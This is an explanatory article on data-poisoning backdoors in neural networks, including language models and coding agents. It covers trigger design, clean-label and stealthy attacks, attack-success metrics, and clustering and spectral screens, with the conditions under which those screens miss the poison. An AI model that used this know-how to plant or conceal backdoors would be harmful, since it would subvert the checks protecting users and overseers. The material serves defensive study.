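# Stealth and durability of data-poisoning backdoors in neural networks

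## What a data-poisoning backdoor is and how its success is measured

A data-poisoning backdoor is a hidden rule that a neural network learns from tampered training examples. When a certain pattern, word or feature (the trigger) appears in an input, the network gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs it behaves normally. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might recognise ordinary stop signs but classify a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers have studied these attacks intensively since 2017, first in image classifiers and later in language models and the software agents built from them.

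Backdoors are hard to find because people usually test a network on ordinary examples, which don't contain the trigger.

### How a few altered examples teach a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer gives a probability for each class, such as stop sign, speed limit or warning. To train the network, engineers collect examples with known labels and measure how far its predictions are from those labels. An algorithm then adjusts the weights many thousands of times to reduce that error. Because the network isn't given a definition of a stop sign, it relies on whatever features predict the label in the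 training data.

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on a smaller dataset for a new task. The user trains either all the layers or only the last few. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, because the existing weights already detect useful features like edges and shapes. The fine-tuned network may also keep anything else the original network learned.

Suppose an attacker takes some pictures of stop signs, adds a small yellow square to each, and labels them "speed limit". These are poisoned samples, and "speed limit" is the target class. The network trains on them along with thousands of clean pictures in which a red octagon is labeled "stop". Only the square distinguishes the poisoned stop signs from the clean ones, so training pushes the weights towards a rule that ties the square to the target class. No clean picture contains the square, so the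 network can learn this rule with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran this experiment on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They trained a network for each of three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks classified 90.3% (square), 94.2% (bomb) and 93.7% (flower) of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph is limited evidence, but it shows that the trigger can be a physical object.

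The average accuracies hide a drop in one class. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A defender with a backdoor-free network for comparison could have noticed this by checking accuracy class by class. With the flower trigger, accuracy on these signs fell only to 84.7%, which would be much easier to attribute to chance.

A yellow square is also easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, made a trigger that is not, by blending a pattern faintly into the whole picture. If x is the original image, k the pattern and α the blend ratio, the altered image is

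αk + (1 − α)x

A pattern of random noise is hard for a person to notice at α = 0.2. Chen and colleagues added 115 images with noise at this level, all labeled as one target person, to a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. When they tested the network on faces with the same noise at α = 0.5, it identified 97.43% of them as the target person. Its accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

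The trigger in that test was stronger than the one in the training data. The same network identified only 53.74% of faces as the target person at α = 0.2, and only 1.83% at α = 0.1, so a success rate means little without the trigger's strength. When Chen and colleagues tried a wrong pattern, the rate was 0%. A defender who tries a few plausible stickers on a suspect model and sees nothing odd therefore has almost no evidence that it is clean.

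Both of these attacks use dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker gives the poisoned samples wrong labels. A reviewer could in principle catch them by comparing each picture with its label, but few people do this for a set of 600,000 pictures. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct, so checking labels doesn't expose the attack. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that belong to the target class. That alone teaches the network a weak rule, because it can already predict the label from the ordinary content of the picture. The attacker therefore also degrades the content slightly, so that the trigger becomes the more reliable clue. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this, using either small calculated changes to the pixels that mislead a network or images from a generative model.

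### Three attackers, and what a defender can check

What a defender can do depends on which part of the process the attacker touched.

A poison-only attacker can alter only some of the training data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the dataset, for instance one dishonest member of a data-collection team. This is the best case for the defender, who holds the dataset, runs the training and has the finished model. The defender can check labels, screen the samples, retrain without the suspicious ones and inspect the result. Crude screens catch little, however. For two of their attacks, Chen and colleagues discarded the 5% of training images farthest from the average image, and none of the discarded images was poisoned. The size of modern datasets makes defense harder. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1%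 of the text used to pretrain a small language model, and the agent built from it responded to the trigger about 92% of the time, even though all the later training was clean.

A malicious trainer controls the whole training run. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer sends a network design and a dataset to a cloud service and gets trained weights back. The trainer can add poisoned samples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write some of the weights by hand. The customer still has her own dataset, but screening it won't reveal the poison, which was only ever on the trainer's machine. She can measure accuracy on examples she held back, inspect the network, and, if she can afford it, train a second network for comparison. *Kerkoporta* (2026) applies this threat model to coding models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning to insert the backdoors.

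A malicious supplier offers a finished model for download. The user may have no training data and often has only the supplier's word for how the model was made. The user can then only test the model's behaviour, inspect its weights, and check its provenance, meaning who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. A malware scan is worth running, but it won't detect poisoned weights, which are just numbers and contain no malicious code. Microsoft explains that an attacker can also hide malicious code in a model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model, and that scanners are a first defence against this.

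A backdoored model may not have been trained on poisoned data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor without retraining. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons is enough, and frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. This is not strictly data poisoning, but someone who has only the weights cannot know in advance which kind of backdoor to look for. The detection result is encouraging, but it concerns only a handful of edited neurons, and a backdoor that ordinary training has spread over many weights could be harder to detect.

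These attacks now matter well beyond image classifiers, where the worry in 2017 was a mislabelled road sign. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report of November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn about attacks on coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code. Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. The danger arises in post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers adapt a language model to its job. A developer who fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset may face a poison-only attacker, and one who downloads a checkpoint may face a malicious supplier. The agent's eventual users may not know that either file exists. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026)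 counts both datasets and checkpoints as parts of an agent's supply chain, along with ordinary software packages.

### Counting successes

Three numbers describe an attack. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, which for a classifier means predicting the target class.

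The poison rate depends on which total is used. In the face-recognition experiment, the 115 poisoned images were about 0.02% of the 600,000 images. But the researchers drew 90 images per person for each pass of training, 115,470 in all, and 115 is 0.1% of that total. Both rates are fair descriptions, though they differ by a factor of about five.

A worse problem with a plain ASR is that it counts images that already belong to the target class. If 100 of 1,000 test images with the trigger belong to that class, a model that classifies every image correctly still assigns those 100 to it. The ASR is then 10%, even though the backdoor has no effect.

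Now suppose the backdoor does work, and the model assigns 580 of the 1,000 images to the target class. The plain ASR is 58%, but 100 of those 580 images belong to that class. If the model also put another 30 there by mistake before the trigger was added, the trigger changed the prediction on only 450 images.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, a study of backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning, report a stricter measure to deal with this, the flip rate. Write y for an image's true class, t for the target class, f(x) for the prediction on the clean image and f(x + δ) for the prediction once the trigger δ is present. Then

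flip rate = (number of images with y ≠ t, f(x) ≠ t and f(x + δ) = t) ÷ (number of images with y ≠ t)

In the example this is 450 out of 900, or 50%. The 30 images that the model had already misclassified count in the denominator but not the numerator, so even a perfect trigger would score 870 out of 900, just under 97%.

When there are few classes, plain ASR can greatly overstate an attack's success. Jin and colleagues tested several attacks on tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour, and made "no tumour" the target. One older attack had a plain ASR of 57.02% but a flip rate of only 1.89%, because nearly all of its apparent successes were images that showed no tumour or that the network already misclassified as "no tumour". Their own attack had a plain ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%, which is still a serious backdoor but a noticeably less reliable one than the ASR suggests.

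Test images that already belong to the target class are less of a problem in the older results. Gu and colleagues put their trigger only on stop signs, so no genuine speed-limit sign could inflate the 90.3%. In the face-recognition experiment, the target was one person among 1,283, whose own pictures would make up less than 0.1% of the images on average. A prediction was also counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, which makes this ASR stricter than most. Comparing ASRs across papers therefore requires checking which images were tested and which predictions were counted.

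### Stealth and durability

"Stealthy" is used even more loosely. *Kerkoporta* uses it to mean performance on clean tasks, which is the same as clean accuracy. The word also has three other meanings that a defender needs to distinguish.

A backdoor can be hidden from the human eye, which researchers can test by showing people the poisoned samples with their labels. Random noise at α = 0.2 would probably pass this test. Chen and colleagues also blended in a cartoon cat at the same ratio, and it was visible, like a watermark. A backdoor can also be hidden in the model's representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input at a chosen layer. To test this, researchers compare the representations of poisoned and clean inputs. A backdoor can also be hidden in the weights, which researchers test by examining the weights for anything unusual.

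Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a backdoor will pass the others. When Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits, they could see in the weights that some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in a road-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The road-sign backdoor was therefore obvious in the pictures and in the network's representations, but not in the first-layer filters.

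Durability is a separate property. It is how well the ASR holds up after further training on clean data, so measuring it requires doing that training and testing again. Gu and colleagues took a US road-sign network with a backdoor and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. For a network retrained from a US network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%, so most of the first network's drop on triggered signs came from the backdoor. This was a mild test because the retraining didn't change the convolutional layers, which contained the neurons that responded to the trigger.

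Fine-tuning can also help the attacker. Jin and colleagues built backdoors that barely respond to the trigger in the released model but become active once the user fine-tunes it on clean data. A low ASR before fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that the fine-tuned model will be safe.

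## Measuring how alike poisoned and clean inputs look to a model

How easily people can see a trigger, such as a yellow square, may be a poor guide to how much it changes a network's internal representation of an input. Researchers therefore compare the representations of poisoned and clean inputs directly. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, each representation is a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. Two inputs can count as alike if their points are close together, lie in the same direction, or belong to the same group. Poisoned and clean inputs may be alike by one of these measures but not by another.

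### Setting up the comparison

Researchers run poisoned and clean inputs through a chosen model up to a chosen layer, then compare the layer's outputs for the two groups. The choice of clean inputs depends on the question. Clean images of the target class show whether poisoned samples stand out among images with the same label. Clean images of the true class show whether the model still treats a poisoned stop sign as a stop sign. Comparing the poisoned images with the same images without the trigger isolates the trigger's effect.

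All of these comparisons require a list of which inputs are poisoned. A researcher who built the attack has one, and so does a defender who plants a test backdoor in her own copy of the data. Someone who has only a suspicious dataset must first separate the poisoned inputs from the clean ones, which data screens attempt to do.

Most studies compare inputs at the layer just before the output, which can hide differences between poisoned and clean inputs. *FLARE* (2024) plots the representations of 2,000 random training images at several depths, with a poison rate of 10%. For a version of BadNets in which the trigger shifts every class to a different one, poisoned and clean samples separated in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but the separation faded in deeper ones. For a similar version of WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, most layers showed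 no clear separation. Checking only the deepest layers would have made the BadNets samples seem much better hidden than they were. Checking every layer takes little extra compute, because one pass through the network produces all the representations.

### Before and after training on the poison

The choice of model matters even more, so it is worth comparing poisoned and clean inputs both in a model trained only on clean data and in the model trained on the poison.

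A poisoned training image might show a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labelled "speed limit". A model trained on clean data recognises stop signs by features such as their red colour and octagonal shape and doesn't associate the square with any class, so it represents the image much like other stop signs. Training on the poisoned data teaches the model to associate the square with the speed-limit class, which shifts its representation of the image away from stop signs and towards speed-limit signs.

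*Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) uses a linear model to explain why the trigger ends up with so much influence. Let x be a clean image, Δ the trigger added to it, and w_s and w_t the weights for the true class and the target class. Suppose the trained model classifies both the clean and the poisoned image as labeled, with a margin of at least τ:

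(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

(w_t − w_s) · (x + Δ) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives

(w_t − w_s) · Δ ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the picture by some margin. This is only an intuition, because deep networks aren't linear, but it fits what researchers see.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, compared two ways of training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after poisoning it with BadNets. When they trained with labels, the poisoned samples formed a separate cluster. When they used self-supervised learning, which learns from the images without their labels, the poisoned samples stayed close to images of their true class. The self-supervised model had seen the poisoned images but not their false labels, and its training randomly altered the images in ways that damage the trigger. A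 defender who has no clean dataset can therefore use such a model in place of one trained on clean data. In it, a poisoned sample's label tends to differ from the labels of its neighbours.

Huang and colleagues saw the same two patterns with a clean-label attack. In this kind of attack, however, a poisoned sample's true class is also the target class, so a poisoned sample near its true class has the same label as its neighbours and can't be detected by a label mismatch.

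He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, measured how far each image lay from the centre of its true class in a clean model, before they added the trigger. They then measured how far the triggered image lay from the centre of the target class in the backdoored model. The two distances were negatively correlated for both BadNets and a blended trigger, meaning that images more typical of their true class tended to end up farther from the target class. Choosing images at random mostly picks typical ones, which makes the poison easier to spot.

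Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named this pattern in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in the trained model, while every other class forms just one. They confirmed it for a range of existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and suggested two reasons for it. First, the model learns a trigger signal strong enough to override everything else in the image, and that signal dominates the representation. Second, recognising a trigger is a separate task from recognising the class, so training does little to encourage the model to mix the two groups. Neither reason makes separation inevitable, and Qi and colleagues designed attacks that suppress it.

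### Distance and angle

The simplest measure is the distance from a sample's representation z to the centre μ of the clean target class, where μ is the average of the clean representations:

d(z) = ‖z − μ‖

A poisoned sample's distance from the class centre means little without the same distance for clean samples. It also does not account for the shape of the class. If the clean samples form a long, thin cloud, a poisoned sample can lie well outside it on the narrow side and still be closer to the centre than many clean samples are.

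The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by taking account of how much the class spreads in each direction. With S as the covariance matrix of the class, it is

d_M² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

He and colleagues work out the case of a class spread evenly over a disc of radius r. As the number of samples grows, d_M² approaches 4‖z‖²/r², where z is measured from the centre of the disc. A point on the edge therefore scores 4, and a point three times as far out scores 36, whatever the units. In practice, S is hard to estimate. With 512 dimensions and only a few hundred images, the estimate has no inverse. If poisoned samples get into the estimate, they pull μ towards themselves and inflate S, which makes them appear less unusual than they are.

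Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose two unrelated images have representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. If a trigger adds (10, 10) to both, the representations become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their similarity rises to 0.995.

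Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found this effect in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They poisoned 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million captioned images. Pairs of natural images had a typical similarity of about 0.1 in the resulting model, while pairs of images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78. That is about five standard deviations higher. They call this gap, in standard deviations, the backdoor z-score. (Their printed formula divides by the variance, which would give about 37 here, but the scores they report are around 5, so they evidently used the standard deviation.)

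The z-scores also showed that a backdoor can be unreliable in a small model. Models with 1 million parameters never acquired it. At 5 million parameters the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

The comparison with natural pairs is essential because in some models all representations share a large common component. Two unrelated photographs might score 0.7 in such a model, so a similarity of 0.78 between triggered images would mean very little.

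### Silhouette score

High similarity among poisoned samples doesn't show that they are apart from the clean ones. The silhouette score addresses this. For one sample, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own group and b its mean distance to the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 3/4 = 0.75, and the sample is much closer to its own group than to the other. If a = 1 and b = 1.1, the score is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the sample is almost equally far from both groups. A negative score means the sample is closer, on average, to the other group than to its own.

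Researchers usually report the average silhouette score over all samples, which can be misleading when the poison rate is low. Suppose the mean distance is 4 between clean samples of a class, 1 between poisoned samples, and 4.5 between the two groups. Each poisoned sample then scores about 0.78 and each clean one about 0.11. If 1% of the class is poisoned, the overall average is about 0.12, which looks like no grouping. Averaging over the poisoned samples separately is better.

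A low silhouette score doesn't prove that poisoned samples are well hidden. Two long, parallel clusters with a narrow gap between them score near zero because the distance between points depends mostly on their positions along the clusters. A straight line through the gap would still separate the clusters perfectly.

### Linear CKA, and the shift it removes

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of representations. Put the representations of n inputs into a matrix X, one row per input, and put a second set for the same inputs into Y, in the same order. The second set might come from another model, or from the same images with a trigger added. Subtract the average row from each matrix, which is the centering. Linear CKA is then

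CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two matrices, each recording how similar every input is to every other. Rotating all the points or scaling them by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

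So does moving them all by the same amount, and for backdoors this is a serious problem. Here are four images in a two-dimensional representation, with a trigger that adds (0, 5) to each:

| Image | Without trigger | With trigger | Either one after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 6) | (−1, −0.5) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 6) | (1, −0.5) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (1, 7) | (−1, 0.5) |
| 4 | (3, 2) | (3, 7) | (1, 0.5) |

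The clean images average (2, 1.5) and the triggered images average (2, 6.5). Subtracting each group's average leaves two identical matrices, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet a straight line separates the groups, because the second coordinate is above 4 for every triggered image and below 4 for every clean one. Their average silhouette is 0.66. CKA is 1 for any other constant shift too. If y_i = x_i + v for every input, the average also moves by v, so subtracting it cancels the shift. A paper that reports a CKA near 1 between clean and triggered inputs as evidence of stealth has therefore not ruled out a constant shift, the most obvious kind of backdoor signal.

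One can test whether a flat boundary separates poisoned from clean representations by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses probes on every layer of a language model, though to look for information about sentiment rather than triggers. The probe needs testing on samples it wasn't trained on. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 513 points in any way, so perfect accuracy on a few hundred training samples isn't evidence that poisoned and clean inputs differ.

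CKA behaves quite differently when only some of the points move, as when a clean dataset is compared with a copy in which 2% of the samples carry a trigger. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reviews work showing that CKA is sensitive to shifts of this kind, and that people can manipulate it without changing how a network behaves. Its sensitivity depends on the size of the shift. For representations with ten dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, moving a random 2% of the points by 20 units in one direction lowers CKA to about 0.34. Moving them by 5 units lowers it only to about 0.94, even though a linear boundary could then correctly classify over 99% of both the moved and the unmoved points.

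*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) treats sensitivity to a few points as a defect. In its test, 98% of the points stay identical, and a reliable measure should stay close to 1. That makes sense for comparing two models in general, but a defender needs a measure that is sensitive to the other 2%, since those are the points she is trying to find.

Small samples also inflate CKA. When features far outnumber samples, the score drifts towards 1 even for unrelated data. For random matrices with 768 features, the expected score is roughly 0.94 with 50 samples and 0.13 with 5,000. A low poison rate often leaves only a few dozen poisoned samples, so a high CKA may reflect the small sample. A debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1, fixes this. Other choices in the calculation also affect the score. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures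 in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that different variants give different values on the same data, so a CKA score is hard to interpret unless the variant is stated.

CKA works well for comparing two models on the same inputs because, unlike cosine similarity, it still recognizes the same arrangement of points when one network has learned it with the axes rotated. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA this way to search for a trigger that makes the representations of two independently trained models differ as much as possible. However, CKA gives one number for the whole set of inputs. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) proposes a version that scores each input, which would be more useful for tracing a difference to particular samples.

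### What t-SNE plots can show

Most of the evidence for latent separability comes from plots. Huang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and *FLARE* all used t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map. It estimates which points are neighbours in the original space, then moves the points on the map until their neighbours match the original ones as closely as possible.

The map preserves neighbourhoods but not distances, so a wide gap between two clusters doesn't mean that they are far apart in the representation, and a large cluster isn't necessarily more spread out than a small one. The layout also changes with the settings and the random starting positions. Researchers can colour the poisoned samples because they already know which ones they are, and a boundary that is obvious with the colours may be hard to find without them.

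The plots are still useful for noticing unexpected patterns, such as a poisoned group that splits into several parts. But comparing how well two attacks are hidden requires a silhouette score or a probe that uses the original representations rather than the plotted points.

### A visible trigger with a good stealth score

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured stealth differently, by comparing mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Liu and colleagues estimated two values for each class at several stages of training. I(X;T) is how much information the last hidden layer T retains about the input image X, and I(T;Y_pred) is how much information T provides about the model's predicted probabilities. In an ordinary network, I(X;T) doesn't change during training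 because the layer preserves tiny traces of every input, so they added random noise inside the network to make the measurement meaningful.

Their stealth score is the average gap between the target class and the other classes on these two values. A lower score means a stealthier attack. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, BadNets had the best score, 0.282, even though its trigger is the most conspicuous. WaNet scored 0.400 and a blended trigger 0.444. FTrojan, which puts its trigger in the image's frequency components and is practically invisible, scored 0.550, the worst of the six attacks. Liu and colleagues explain that a small patch leaves the rest of the picture intact, so the model keeps its ordinary features alongside the trigger and predicts poisoned images about as confidently as clean ones. A pattern blended over the whole image degrades those features, and the model discards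 them.

The BadNets advantage is narrower than it sounds. It comes from I(T;Y_pred), where the BadNets gap is 0.174 and every other attack's is at least 0.415. On I(X;T), WaNet does better, with a gap of 0.326 against 0.390 for BadNets. A clean-label attack also scored slightly better than BadNets when Liu and colleagues lowered the poison rate to 1% (0.465 against 0.480), and again on a dataset of house numbers (0.493 against 0.532). They note that the clean-label attack used a different poison rate, so those comparisons aren't quite fair.

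More importantly, the paper's t-SNE plots show the BadNets samples forming a separate cluster early in training and staying separate to the end. Two groups can hold the same amount of information and still lie far apart, so a good stealth score is no evidence that an attack would escape a screen that looks for clusters.

### The direction of a trigger

If a trigger adds roughly the same vector to every representation, that vector is worth finding, even though CKA throws it away. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for it in a type of network that cuts an image into patches. The network carries a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch through its layers, along with a class token from which it makes its prediction. At each layer, they subtracted the representation of a clean image from that of the same image with the trigger,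 and averaged over many images:

r = average of (triggered − clean)

Any two sets of images have an average difference, so finding one does not show that it affects the model's behaviour. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on 33 backdoored models with an attack success rate of at least 90%. When they added the difference, r, to all the tokens of clean images, the models assigned 93.7% of those images to the target class. When they subtracted it from triggered images, the models classified 53.8% correctly, up from 2.1%. Changing only the class token had a weaker effect, with the models assigning 67.6% of clean images to the target class and classifying 21.3% of triggered images correctly.

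They then removed the direction from the weights. For a weight matrix W that writes into the tokens, and r̂ the direction scaled to length 1, the new weights are

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

so that the layer can no longer write anything along r̂. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy only slipped from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is strong evidence that a single direction carries most of the backdoor in these models. The exception was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where one model still had an ASR of 53.9%.

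The direction appears at different depths for different triggers. Adding r to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers for a fixed visible pattern, but the class token carried the signal only in later layers. The signal reached the class token sooner for faint triggers spread over the whole image, such as WaNet's. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each patch contains enough of a faint, image-wide change for the network to detect it there, while a fixed pattern looks different from patch to patch. Checking only the class token in the first few layers would probably reveal nothing for either kind of trigger.

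Computing r requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. Adversarial examples, which are images with small calculated changes that cause a wrong prediction, might sometimes substitute for it. Karayalçin and colleagues made such changes to clean CIFAR-100 images, using models trained with a 10% poison rate. In the WaNet model, changes that pushed an image into the target class had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the trigger direction at layer 7, compared with −0.18 for changes that pushed it into another class. In the BadNets model, both averages were 0.08. This method might therefore help expose a faint trigger like WaNet's, but apparently not a visible patch like BadNets'. Even the WaNet model classified only about 4% of the altered images as the target class, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which class that was.

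### Choosing a measure

Each measure suits a particular question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does a poisoned sample stand out from clean samples with the same label? | Distance to the centre of the clean target class, adjusted for its spread |
| Do triggered inputs resemble one another unusually closely? | Cosine similarity between pairs, compared with natural pairs |
| Do poisoned samples form a group of their own? | Silhouette score, averaged over the poisoned samples |
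| Can a straight cut separate poisoned from clean? | Linear probe, tested on new samples |
| Do two models arrange the same inputs in the same way? | CKA, preferably debiased |
| Does the trigger's shift cause the wrong prediction? | Adding or removing the trigger direction |

The silhouette score and the accuracy of a linear probe are the most informative pair of measures for judging whether a data screen is likely to work, when taken at several layers of the model trained on the poisoned data. If both are high, a clustering algorithm has a good chance of finding the poison. If the probe succeeds but the silhouette score is near zero, the model represents poisoned and clean inputs differently, but an algorithm without a list of poisoned samples may well miss the boundary. If the probe also fails on new samples, a simple screen has little to find at those layers.

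## Screening training data by the groups it forms inside the model

If poisoned samples form a separate cluster in a trained model's representations, a defender who holds the training data can look for that cluster and delete it. Qi and colleagues describe the procedure these screens share. The defender first trains a model on the full suspect dataset, because the separation appears only once a model has learned the trigger. She then runs every training sample through the model, sorts the resulting representations by label, and tests whether those within each label form one cluster or two. If she finds a second cluster, she deletes its samples and trains a new model on the rest.

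Sorting by label matters because classes usually differ from each other much more than poisoned samples differ from clean ones. Within the target class, the trigger's effect is easier to see.

Two numbers measure how well a screen works. The elimination rate is the share of poisoned samples it removes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean samples it removes by mistake. Calculating either rate requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so a defender with a real dataset has to rely on rates measured in experiments.

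### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the samples of a class are most spread out. Let r_i be the representation of sample i, among n samples with the same label. The method first finds their average:

μ = (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

It subtracts μ from every representation, which centers the class on zero. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the direction v, of length 1, along which the centered samples have the greatest variance. Each sample's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

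τ_i = ((r_i − μ) · v)²

A sample scores highly if it lies far from the average along v, in either direction. The user supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in a class, and the method deletes 1.5 times that many samples from every class, starting with the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabeled images to the target class, with a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. In one attack with "bird" as the target class, 250 poisoned images produced an ASR of 74.2%. The screen missed 57 of them, but retraining still reduced the ASR to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. This comparison is essential because a network without a backdoor also assigns some triggered images to the target class. In another attack, a clean network did so with 8.0% of triggered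 images and the retrained network with 8.3%.

The same calculation failed on raw pixels because the trigger's signal was too weak there, but training amplifies it. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned cars to the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where attacks reached a 100% success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

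### When the direction of greatest variance misses the poison

Spectral Signatures works only if the poison creates more variance than anything else in the class. How much it creates is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction e of the samples in a class is poisoned, and the trigger shifts them all by a distance D along one direction. The average of the whole class then moves by eD. The clean samples end up eD from the new average and the poisoned ones (1 − e)D from it, so the shift adds this much variance:

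(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

Suppose 3% of the class is poisoned, so e = 0.03. The clean samples have a variance of 1 in the trigger's direction and 2 in the direction where they vary most, perhaps because of lighting.

| | D = 10 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance added by the poison | 2.91 | 0.26 |
| Total variance in the trigger's direction | 3.91 | 1.26 |
| Largest variance among clean samples | 2 | 2 |
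| Direction the method picks | The trigger's | Lighting |

With D = 10, poisoned samples score about 95 on average and clean ones about 1, so the screen finds nearly all the poison. With D = 3, the screen scores images by their lighting. If poisoned and clean images vary equally in lighting, deleting the top 4.5% of the class removes about 4.5% of the poison, no better than deleting images at random.

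A smaller attack is also harder to find. At e = 0.03, the shift must exceed about 5.9 for the trigger's direction to come first, and at e = 0.01 it must exceed about 10. Tran and colleagues prove a similar condition. If no direction has a variance above σ² within either group, the method is sure to separate them when

D² ≥ 6σ² / e

In the example, this requires a shift of at least 20. The method often works with a smaller shift, as it did with D = 10, but without a guarantee.

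### SPECTRE

With D = 3, the poison is three standard deviations from the clean samples in its own direction. Lighting hides it only because lighting varies more. Whitening corrects this by dividing the values in each direction by the clean samples' standard deviation in that direction, as the Mahalanobis distance does. The variance due to lighting falls from 2 to 1, while the variance in the trigger's direction stays at 1.26 and is now the largest. If both groups are bell-shaped, deleting the top 4.5% now removes about three-quarters of the poison.

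The defender doesn't know which samples are clean. If she rescales by the spread of the whole class, poison included, every direction has a variance of exactly 1 and none stands out. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the clean average and covariance with robust statistics, which are methods designed to be nearly right even when some of the data is corrupt. It repeatedly discards samples that are too extreme for a bell-shaped distribution and recalculates both.

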